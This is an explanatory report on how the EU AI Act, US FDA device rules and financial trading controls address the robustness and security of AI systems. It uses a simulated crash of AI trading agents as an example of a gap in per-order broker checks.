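Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their use. Where appropriate, their makers must guard against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so standards bodies and regulators have to decide what level is appropriate. Article 14 requires that a person be able to interrupt the system.

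The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and credit scoring but not trading agents. Many AI medical devices also qualify as high-risk. The Act originally applied its high-risk duties to listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must test these models adversarially and protect them against theft and tampering.

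In the United States, the rules depend on what a product is for. Since 2023, makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance that asks makers of AI devices to consider threats such as data poisoning. These rules usually do not cover a general chatbot that its developer does not intend for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their medicines.

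Financial rules written before language models require some limits outside the model. Under the US market access rule of 2010, brokers must automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These controls would stop an agent from placing a very large order, but they are weaker against many small ones. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, each agent sold only 300 shares, all of which it already owned. A broker checking those orders one at a time would have had little reason to block any of them.

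In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI trading agents, according to Wang and Saxena.
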